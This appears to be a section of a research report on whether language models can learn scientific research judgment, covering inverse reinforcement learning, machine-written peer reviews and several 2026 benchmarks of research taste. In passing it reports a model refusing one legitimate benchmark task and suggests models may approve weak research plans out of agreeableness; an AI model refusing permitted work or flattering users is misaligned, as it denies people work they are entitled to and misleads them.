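Suppose half of all research groups favour small, informative experiments and the other half favour large ones. When a group has enough compute for either, it chooses a small experiment 80% of the time if it favours small ones and 30% of the time if it favours large ones. If such a group runs a small experiment, the chance that it favours small ones rises from 50% to 73%. If the group had only eight GPUs, it had to run a small experiment, so the chance stays at 50%.

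Now suppose that 90% of groups have only eight GPUs and that papers do not report what each group had. Groups that favour small experiments then run them 98% of the time, and other groups run them 93% of the time. Seeing a group run a small experiment therefore raises the chance that it favours them to only 51%. A model could still learn from many such papers what groups prefer on average, but only if it had some other way to learn how many groups had enough GPUs to choose.

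Inverse reinforcement learning is the general study of this problem. It tries to infer the reward behind observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. Ng and Russell (2000) showed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that many rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a reward that is equal for every action makes any behaviour optimal.

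Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was the best possible. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, the process that turns wants into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π:

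p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two. The group's small experiments therefore fit all of these explanations:

- The group values informative experiments and chooses fairly well.
- The group has no preferences and would run small experiments whatever it wanted.
- The group wants exactly what it does at each moment, and always gets it.
- The group values uninformative experiments and chooses fairly badly.

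People would normally reject the last three as too strange and keep the simplest sensible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether a preference for simplicity is enough. They measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. In any reasonable programming language, the second and third explanations are among the shortest possible. The fourth is about as short as the first because it only reverses the reward and the planner. They also argue, without a full proof, that the sensible explanation is longer than the strange ones because it must specify all of a person's biases.

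The observer needs an assumption about what people want or how rationally they act, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. More observations would not replace it, because the result holds even when the observer can predict the person's behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people must share some normative assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational.

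One such assumption, made by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, is that people choose better options more often than worse ones, with a known amount of randomness. This removes much of the ambiguity about what people value, but not all of it. If a group can be in ten situations with three options in each, its reward function has 30 numbers. The probabilities of the three options add up to 1, so the group's behaviour supplies only two independent numbers per situation, or 20 in total. The ten missing numbers correspond to the long-term value of being in each situation. An observer therefore can't tell whether the group ran an experiment for its result or for what the experiment made possible later, such as reusing its script.

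Cao and colleagues proved that observing the same preferences in two sufficiently different environments removes this ambiguity, apart from a constant that does not affect any choice. A group that chose experiments with eight GPUs one year and 800 the next could provide such a comparison. The observer would have to know each option's likely results in both years, and the group's preferences would have to stay the same. If the group also makes systematic mistakes, such as persisting with projects because it has already spent money on them, the planner is again unknown and a second environment may not be enough.

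Stated reasons can narrow the possibilities more directly. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) studies a robot arm that learns how to hand over a coffee mug from demonstrations and short instructions. If the demonstrated path curves, that might mean the arm should avoid a nearby laptop or stay close to the person. The instruction "stay away" does not specify what to avoid, but together with the path it points to the laptop. The method performed up to 15% better than earlier ones with as little as about a fifth of the data. The earlier methods also used instructions, so these figures measure the benefit of using instructions better, not of adding them.

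A model could also ask for the missing reasons. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) assumed that features a person cares about vary little between demonstrations. Their robot asks about features that vary widely, and learned preferences better this way than from random questions or passively collected data. If a research group always ran five repeats but used between one and 60 GPUs, a model might infer that repeats matter to the group and ask about the GPUs.

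Reviews and issue threads are the best public sources of stated reasons. These reasons are not always reliable, since people describe their own values differently depending on details as small as the order of the questions.

How much this matters depends on what the model is for. A model can recommend good experiments without information about why past researchers chose theirs, if outcomes show which experiments answered their questions. But outcomes don't show which questions were worth answering, and the researchers' reasons matter when conditions change. If most published experiments come from groups with eight GPUs, a model that imitates them may recommend small experiments to a group with thousands. Reporting the available computing power in each paper would take little effort and partly fix this problem.

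### Individual and population judgment

Researchers with the same budget and the same information may still choose differently. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, tried to separate what a researcher shares with others from what is personal. Their system has three parts:

1. A language model scores each research proposal from 0 to 3 on generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. These scores are the same for every researcher.
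2. A population model gives each criterion a weight and adds rules for particular kinds of proposal.
3. For each researcher, the system adjusts the weights and may add personal rules, using that researcher's choices between pairs of proposals.

Leaving the rules aside, the system predicts a choice between proposals A and B from a weighted sum:

preference for A = sum over criteria of weight × (A's score − B's score)

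Suppose proposal A scores 3 for novelty and 1 for generality, and proposal B scores 1 and 3. A researcher who gives novelty a weight of 2 and generality a weight of 1 scores A 2 points higher than B. A colleague with the opposite weights scores B 2 points higher. If you average their weights, the model scores the proposals equally, even though both researchers have strong preferences.

"Hindsight" in the paper's title refers to how the first two parts are trained. A teacher model receives information about what happened after each proposal, including results and citations, and uses it to revise the written scoring guide and rules. The finished system is given only what was available at the time of the proposal.

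Seven researchers who work on quantum algorithms each compared 25 pairs of proposals. The system learned from 15 of each researcher's comparisons and predicted the other 10. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right whichever proposal came first, and the scoring gave more weight to pairs on which the researcher was more confident.

| Method | Score on the researchers' choices |
|---|---|
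| GPT-5.5 with the 15 comparisons in its prompt | 0.479 |
| Best competing method for learning personal preferences | 0.642 |
| Population model alone | 0.680 |
| Population model with personal weights | 0.679 |
| Population model with personal weights and rules | 0.693 |

The 15 comparisons added 0.013 to the population model's score, or about one of the 70 test answers. They helped more when Fan and colleagues used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, raising the score from 0.538 to 0.613, though the score was higher after 13 comparisons than after 15. Most of what the system could predict about these researchers therefore came from the population model.

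The average hides some sharp disagreements. Two of the researchers judged the same ten pairs and made opposite choices on five, as often as expected by chance. A population model makes one prediction per pair, so it could not match both researchers on any of those five. The system matched both on one of the five with personal weights and on three with personal rules. Its accuracy rose from four to eight out of ten for one researcher but fell from seven to six for the other. It also predicted disagreement on two pairs where both had made the same choice. Fan and colleagues present these two researchers as an illustration, so the example does not show how common such disagreement is.

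The "population" labels in this study also come from language models, not researchers. Each label is a majority vote by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which were given later citations and other reactions to the work. The results show that a shared starting point helps, but they don't show how far individual researchers differ from the consensus of their field.

An averaged record could lose the unusual judgment that opens a new field. If nine researchers in ten dismiss an idea and the tenth would spend years on it, a model trained on majority verdicts learns to dismiss it. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* argues more broadly that statistical learning works best on cases like those in the training data, and that the most important discoveries are unlike those cases. Collins and Thorne similarly worry that citation statistics would rule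 out every radical idea.

The loss comes mainly from the labels. Average ratings, acceptance decisions and citation totals merge people's opinions, but the underlying texts still contain dissenting reviews and lone papers. Much as the chess models distinguished strong players from weak ones, a model of research could predict that a minority of researchers would strongly support a proposal. A funder might want to see that proposal even if its average rating was low.

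Recovering minority opinions does not reveal which are right. Most ideas that nearly everyone in a field dismisses probably deserve it, and the record is a poor guide to the exceptions because people write histories of the dissenters who succeeded. A model that learned from those histories might overrate stubbornness, just as it would overrate type A in the example with the two types of pilot. It would need records of unusual bets, including failed ones, written before anyone knew the results.

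### Private decisions

Some decisions leave no public trace. A supervisor talks a student out of working on a problem over lunch, or colleagues agree not to trust a result from a particular laboratory. Inside a company, managers decide which of several designs gets most of the computing budget, when to stop an expensive training run, and which findings to keep secret. Public records therefore lack many decisions not to start something and many about how to divide a large budget between projects.

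Secrecy also skews the public record differently from publication bias, because companies have reason to hide methods that work. A model trained on public text might recommend testing an idea that several companies already use, or infer from the lack of papers that nobody thought the idea worthwhile.

Some of this knowledge later becomes public, like the explanation for the laser builders' upside-down capacitor. A company can also train a model on its own messages, meeting notes and failed runs. So private work limits what models can learn from public records more than it limits what they could learn from text in general. Conversations that nobody records are missing from public and private text alike.

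### Reviews and code written by language models

The public record is also changing, because researchers increasingly use language models to write it. Wu and colleagues looked for signs of this in conference reviews. They discarded reviews containing none of the words language models tend to overuse, then compared how well each remaining review matched reference reviews by experts and by language models. They flagged 9,775 ICLR reviews from 2024 and 2025, about 15% of the total, and 5,884 NeurIPS reviews from 2023 and 2024, about 18%.

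These figures are rough. The statistical method was designed to estimate the share of machine-written text in a large collection, so it is less reliable for a single review. It also cannot distinguish a reviewer who asked a model to correct grammar from one who asked it for an opinion. Other estimates are similar. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that reviewers used language models for at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews, and *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a 2025 estimate of 21% for ICLR from Pangram, which sells detection software.

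At ICLR, the flagged reviews devoted more of their comments to summarising the paper and fewer to its originality and clarity. The difference was small at NeurIPS, possibly because nearly all of its public reviews are of accepted papers. If language models make reviewers less likely to discuss originality, reviews will contain fewer of the comments most relevant to choosing a research problem.

However, the comparison reviews came from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Review forms, submissions and reviewers' habits may also have changed since then. Comparing flagged and unflagged reviews of the same papers would have been more convincing. Wu and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of whether the flagged ICLR reviews gave more or less attention to replicability.

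They suggest that reviewers mostly use models to help write reviews, not to choose scores, because the topics a flagged review mentioned had almost no correlation with its score. This is weak evidence, since a model could influence a score without changing how often a review mentions each topic. The earlier study of ICLR 2024 found that reviews written with a model's help tended to give higher scores.

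Even a modest share of machine-written reviews could affect a model trained on them. If 15% of reviews are partly machine-written and spread randomly across papers, about 48% of papers with four reviews have at least one. Reviewers who rely on the same language model may also share its mistakes, which averaging their scores would not remove. A new model trained on these reviews would learn partly from older models, and it would score higher on a test that used the same reviews as labels if it agreed with those older models.

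Code histories have a similar problem, though Wu and colleagues studied only reviews. A commit may carry a researcher's name even if a language model suggested the change and wrote the message. The researcher still chose to accept the change, but accepting a reasonable suggestion requires less judgment than thinking of it. A model trained on such commits could learn another model's habits as if they were a researcher's priorities.

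Training only on records from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would mostly avoid text written by language models, but the model would miss the questions researchers have learned to ask since then. Such text is less of a problem for measured results than for reviews or commit messages. If a change to a program lowers its error rate on a sound test, that result is equally useful for training whether a person or a language model proposed the change.

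## Tests of research judgment in current models

Current models have already trained on much of the public record, with its gaps, so researchers can test what judgment these models have. Four tests from 2026 produced very different results. In one, the best model designed experiments more efficiently than human experts, while in another, most models did about as well as chance when choosing between research proposals.

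### Agreement with experienced researchers

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same research proposals as experienced AI safety researchers. The team started from 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested questions that could have led to these proposals, and the team removed some and added others to reach a list of 45. One question was why defences against malicious instructions do well on tests but fail against new attacks in real use. Opus 4.6 then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to the questions.

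Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, judged the new proposals. Four of them worked on each question, in three steps:

1. Each researcher scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong.
2. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
3. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher reported strong confidence in both judgments after the discussion and scored the two at least 2 points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166.

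This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The team checked the labels against the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. Researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons before any discussion, barely better than guessing. Agreement was 68% among judgments made with strong confidence after discussion.

Across all judgments, agreement was slightly lower after the discussion (49%) than before it. Among confident judgments, it rose from 59% to 68%, but these figures come from only 76 and 65 comparisons, so the improvement could be due to chance. Requiring a 2-point gap improved agreement more clearly.

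Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In another 23% they had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. Judgment matters most in the last two kinds of disagreement, and the confidence filter probably removes many of them.

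Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would match the final labels 77% of the time. The estimate is rough because most of the pairs combine proposals written for different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. The team therefore took a score for each proposal from researchers outside the original discussion and compared the two. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, they report 83% agreement.

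The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the weakest about 41%. Each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, so even Fable 5 is only narrowly better than chance.

Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs of proposals from different questions. Together with its overall score, this implies about 23% on the 18 pairs from the same question. A score so far below 50% suggests a consistent mistake. The team instructed both researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but models' explanations relied on the question in 42% of the same-question pairs, compared with 5% of the others. Hiding the question raised models' scores on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 percentage points. Part of the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers may therefore come from a mistake that better prompting could correct.

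Even a perfect score would show only that a model agrees with a small group of researchers about proposals that another model wrote and nobody carried out.

### Designing experiments for a set problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores a model's research judgment by the results of the experiments it designs. The model being tested, the Researcher, receives a problem and a way to score solutions. It describes an experiment in words, and a separate agent, the Coder, writes and runs the code. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a model gains little by being a better programmer. The Researcher reads the resulting report and designs the next experiment, repeating this until it has used 40 hours on an H100 (a processor common in AI data centres) or five days have passed.

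Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that they stay out of training data, but they published another task that they did not use. In that task, the Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection, and the score is that model's average prediction error across the languages. In a sample exchange, the first experiment gives every language an equal share with no filtering, as a baseline. Later experiments might remove spam or repeat the small collection of Zulu text more often.

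For the human comparison, 24 experts worked under the same limits and with the same Coder, and at least two attempted each task. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and the University of Oxford, and each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field beforehand. The comparison used the best expert attempt on each task.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time, to reach the same score

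Two runs seldom end at the same score, so the comparison uses the final score of the weaker run. If an expert finishes a 40-hour run with a score that the model reached after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model finishes a 40-hour run on a second task with a score that the expert reached after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. The geometric mean of the two multipliers is the square root of 2 × 0.25, or about 0.7, so overall the model uses computing time less efficiently than the expert.

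Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because a model's multiplier often varies enormously from task to task. The figure is also indirect. The multiplier does not measure how far a model exceeds an expert's final score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the result into human terms. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding it for everyone barely changed the model's result. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68 on the same seven tasks, with an interval that includes 1.

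The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, on a scale where 0 is a deliberately weak solution and 1 is the expert's result.

Both trends can be right, because many hours of computing late in a run may improve the result only slightly. If an expert's score rises by 5% in the second half of a 40-hour run, a model that is 5% ahead at every stage reaches the expert's final score in 20 hours, which gives it a multiplier of 2 for a slightly better result.

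When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster of the two trends into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the median date for artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the ability to choose problems, which TasteVal does not test, improves at the same rate.

The run records show that the strongest experts accounted for random variation better than Fable 5.1 did. They first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. If it had run the padding team's experiment, it might never have found that the effect disappears in two of five runs.

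The successful runs also contained little invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions. It found that about 72% combined published components, 20% adjusted a known recipe, and 8% changed a component in some structural way. It found no component that was new to the literature, either in these or in the experts' submissions, so a competitor could evidently win at these tasks without a new idea.

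Eight tasks with quick, reliable scores are a narrow sample of AI research, and outsiders cannot check how representative they are because the tasks are secret. However, an average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, so a model with an expert's budget might do better still.

### Choosing which experiments to run

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had the models choose the research question. Six models read seven papers on language processing, all from August and September 2026 so that little follow-up work existed. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, once alone and once as a team of copies that drafted and criticised proposals. It then set a threshold for each result, estimated the probability of passing it, and ranked the five experiments by how worthwhile they were to run.

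One model's provider refused a request, which left 415 proposals. Separate agents attempted all of them, including those ranked last, and obtained results for 412. Each attempt was limited to 45 minutes on one processor.

Three other language model instances audited the results, and two more searched for earlier work. By their labels, 194 of the 415 experiments (47%) were sound, valuable and new. An experiment was sound if it followed its plan and used a valid method, and valuable if it scored at least 2 out of 3 for research value. Reviewing models judged that only 73 of the 194 also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would think of. One paper included an argument that its method was correct, and the four larger models all began with the same check of that argument, whether they worked alone or in teams.

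The experiment a model ranked first was the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. This is not clear evidence of judgment, because picking the experiment the model had written down first worked about as well. The ranking's advantage over that rule was 3 percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15). Top-ranked experiments were also sound, valuable and new no more often than random picks.

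The order in which models wrote the experiments explains much of this. They tended to write obvious experiments first and then rank the experiments roughly in the order written. They also seem to have preferred safe experiments, since 47% of first choices passed their own thresholds, compared with 29% of last choices. A researcher who could run only one of the five experiments would have little evidence that the ranking was worth following, though the interval is wide enough to include a useful advantage.

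Passing a threshold is a poor measure of success. Four sets of proposals tested whether a model's own errors do more harm than random errors of the same size, and the reviewers thought all four results supported the idea. Three passed with a threshold of 5 percentage points, while the fourth failed with a threshold of 8. A model that sets stricter thresholds can therefore look worse at designing experiments when it is being more careful.

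Kanke also scored the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure). The models scored 0.192, better than the 0.240 from always forecasting the usual pass rate. But fresh copies of the models did about as well after seeing only the paper and the five proposals, so there is no clear sign that reading the code and searching the literature helped.

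This test did not compare the models with humans, and models made every judgment of quality. Two of the three auditing models were among the six being tested, and the auditors rated an experiment's value after seeing its result. They also tended to rank obvious follow-ups higher, so they might have undervalued an unusual choice. Because the models knew that every experiment would run, they may have ranked less carefully than they would with a limited budget.

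### Proposals compared with a field's later papers

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the four tests, compared more than 90,000 proposals written by models with papers that researchers published from January to August 2026. Six models wrote the proposals after searching the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (programs that predict how an environment will change) and automated research.

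The first comparison concerns the works that each document cites:

overlap = works cited by both / works cited by either

If a proposal and a paper each cite 20 works and have 8 in common, the overlap is 8 of 32 distinct works, or 25%. The team matched each proposal to its closest paper and each paper to its closest proposal, averaged the overlaps in each direction, and combined the two averages. To compare ideas, the team had a language model summarise each document's type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model judged which of these matched, and rarer matches counted for more.

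Researchers' papers do not match one another closely either. In machine learning systems, the 2026 papers scored 20.8 out of 100 on citations and 13.6 on ideas when the team compared them with each other. Across the four areas, models' scores were about 26% of the researchers' scores on citations and 18% on ideas.

Most sets contained only 300 proposals, while the human papers numbered from 1,136 to 5,188 per area, so the models had fewer chances to produce a match. Zhong and colleagues enlarged the sets for two models to the size of the human ones. Matching increased only gradually and plateaued well below the human level, so the number of proposals explains little of the gap.

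Models identified the same problems as researchers far more often than they proposed the same solutions. For example, a paper and a model's proposal both addressed the delay caused by moving parts of a large network in and out of fast memory. The researchers retrained the component that selects the parts so that it would reuse recent ones. The model proposed leaving the network unchanged and predicting which parts it would need next.

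A proposal that nobody pursued could still be a good one, as with the alternative directions in the test by Trehan and Chopra. Proposals may also have failed to match the field because researchers writing in 2026 could respond to new results that the models could not look up. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked 11 experienced reviewers to assess 96 proposals and 96 papers without knowing which were which.

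| Reviewers' average score out of 100 | Overall rating | Feasibility | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that matched a proposal | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Proposals that matched a paper | 39.2 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| Papers that matched no proposal | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 |
| Proposals that matched no paper | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |

Proposals that matched no paper had the lowest expected success, which counts against the idea that they were overlooked opportunities. But their overall rating was only slightly below that of the matching proposals. The reviewers guessed that a model had written 86% of the proposals, compared with 39% of the papers, and this suspicion may have lowered some scores. All the papers also came from projects that had gone well enough to write up, whereas nobody had tried the proposals.

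Models that matched more human ideas did not get higher overall ratings. Llama 4 Scout, from Meta, matched the most but had the lowest rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and had the highest, 46.9, close to the papers' average of 49.5. The matching score may therefore reward proposals that resemble common work, regardless of quality. None of the six models was among the strongest of 2026, so stronger models might do better.

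### Why the results differ

Some of the differences in results come from testing different models, but the same model can do well on one test and badly on another. Opus 5.0 was near chance on TASTE, but its multiplier on four TasteVal tasks was 1.12, about the level of the best experts. The tests differ in who chooses the problem, what information the model gets before its scored choice, and what makes a choice correct.

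| Test | Who chooses the problem | Feedback along the way | What counts as a good choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE | The model that wrote the proposals | None | Agreement with an experienced researcher |
| TasteVal | The test's designers | A score after each experiment | A high final score, reached quickly |
| rTaste | The model under test, after reading a paper | None | Auditing models' opinion of the finished experiment |
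| IdeaTaste | The model under test, within a research area | None | Similarity to papers published later |

Feedback makes individual choices less important. If each of a model's experiments has a 20% chance of leading to an improvement, a series of ten independent experiments has an 89% chance of including at least one success, and the scores show which experiments worked. The experts in TasteVal had the same feedback, so the comparison was fair, but the test rewards steady trial and error as well as the ability to pick the right experiment at the start.

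Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the scores and the scoring method on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts always had scores, and they might have slowed down just as much without them.

A fifth test, TASTE-BENCH, gives clearer evidence that models struggle when they have to anticipate results. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, found 502 points in records of AI agents at work where the agent could have gone in either of two directions. They knew which was better because another attempt at the same task had taken the other direction, or because the agent later gave up and changed course. A model reads the record up to that point and chooses a direction. It has to choose correctly with the two options presented in both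 orders, so guessing scores 25%.

The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%, although it was near chance on TASTE. Pan and colleagues then had a model sort the questions by when the deciding evidence appeared. Fourteen models averaged 62.3% when a decisive fact was already in the record, but 21.0% when only substantial further work would reveal it. Two models improved little or not at all when they repeated the test with more reasoning. The categories are approximate because the sorting model knew the correct answers, and only 112 of the questions came from research tasks. Still, the drop fits the pattern in the other tests. In TasteVal, a model can run an experiment to make an uncertain choice easier, but in TASTE it has only the proposals.

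A model with better judgment than the researchers in TASTE would lose marks each time it disagreed with them. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) has the same limitation. It compares AI systems' ideas, experiment designs and papers with the human originals from 152 published papers, so a design that improved on the original could score badly. TasteVal avoids this by scoring results, but it can do so only because somebody has already chosen a problem with a clear score.

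### What the scores reveal about training data

Opus 5.5's success on TasteVal does not show that it learned experimental design from papers and reviews. AI companies also train models with reinforcement learning, often on automatically scored programming tasks, which resemble TasteVal's tasks much more closely than journal articles do. The companies disclose little about this training or the private data they use.

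Failures are just as hard to interpret. Fable 5 may have learned a good deal about research proposals from public text, then learned in later training to pay too much attention to the question in its prompt. Similarly, a model that approves weak research plans on SoundnessBench may have learned to be agreeable.

Comparing older and newer models does not show how much exposure to the answers affects scores. In IdeaTaste, two models trained before 2026 reached about 26% of the human level on ideas, while four later models, whose training data might include the 2026 papers, reached about 14%. Any exposure evidently gave the later models no large advantage, but the two groups also differ in size, maker and training methods, any of which could explain the gap.

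A better-controlled test compares one model's results before and after its knowledge cutoff. *PreScience* (2026) asks models to predict what a new paper will contribute and scores how closely the prediction resembles the real paper. From the month before each model's cutoff to the month after, GPT-5.2's score fell from 5.71 to 5.60, Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 5.05 to 5.01, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 4.90 to 5.06. Remembering the papers therefore seems to have contributed little to the scores. The comparison cannot show where the remaining skill came from, because each model had the same training on earlier literature when predicting papers from either month.

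The fine-tuning studies come closer to testing whether research records teach judgment, because they compare one model before and after it trains on a known record. Wen and colleagues made GPT-4.1 much better at forecasting results by training it on published comparisons. Pan and colleagues obtained a similar result with records of agents' work. They trained a model on the reasoning of a teacher that had been told which direction succeeded, and the model then made better choices on new tasks and solved more software problems.

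These studies show that labelled records can improve particular choices, though some of the improvement may come from practice with the test format. They do not establish how much judgment a model gets from the raw record during pretraining.

### An experiment with and without a record

A direct test would train otherwise identical models with and without a given record. For peer reviews, it could work as follows:

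1. Start several copies of a model from the same point and train them on the same papers.
2. Give one copy the reviews of those papers. Give a second an equal amount of other scientific text, so that the first has no advantage in quantity.
3. Give a third copy the same reviews attached to the wrong papers. If it does as well as the first, the model has learned how reviewers write but little about how they judge particular work.
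4. Put every copy through the same later training.
5. Ask each to choose between experiments that people propose after the knowledge cutoff, then run all the experiments and score the choices by how well the results answer the question.

The researchers would also have to remove copies of the reviews from the other training text, since people quote reviews in blogs and forums. They should test the models before and after a little fine-tuning on the task, because the work on journal tiers suggests that some of what a model has learned appears only after fine-tuning.

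Nobody appears to have published such an experiment for research judgment. The closest design is in a study of scientific writing, *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It compares two versions of a model, both further pretrained on 1.8 million papers from 2006 to January 2026. One version trained on the plain papers, and the other on the same papers with an added plan and a passage of reasoning before each section. Both then received the same fine-tuning. The study's new writing benchmark uses tasks based on papers from February to June 2026.

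The added reasoning improved the model's writing and preserved its general reasoning ability. But a language model had written that reasoning after reading the finished papers, so it only reconstructed how the authors might have planned them. Xu and colleagues also did not test whether the model chose better research questions or experiments. Other researchers could adapt their design by replacing the invented reasoning with real reviews, issue threads or ordered code histories such as those in ResearchTrails.

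Continued pretraining costs less than training a model from scratch, but the starting model was probably trained on many reviews already, which would make the effect of adding more look small. Using reviews written after its original training cutoff would reduce this problem. A small model would also be cheaper, but a negative result from one would prove little, since GPT-3.5 gained much less than GPT-4.1 from the same published comparisons.

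The test would need to be much larger than TASTE. If two models each choose correctly about 65% of the time, a difference between them on 92 pairs must reach about 14 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take roughly 2,000 pairs, or somewhat fewer because both models answer the same ones. In rTaste, proposing and running five small experiments cost about $15 when a model worked alone, so 4,000 such experiments, two per pair, would cost around $12,000. Training the models would probably cost far more.
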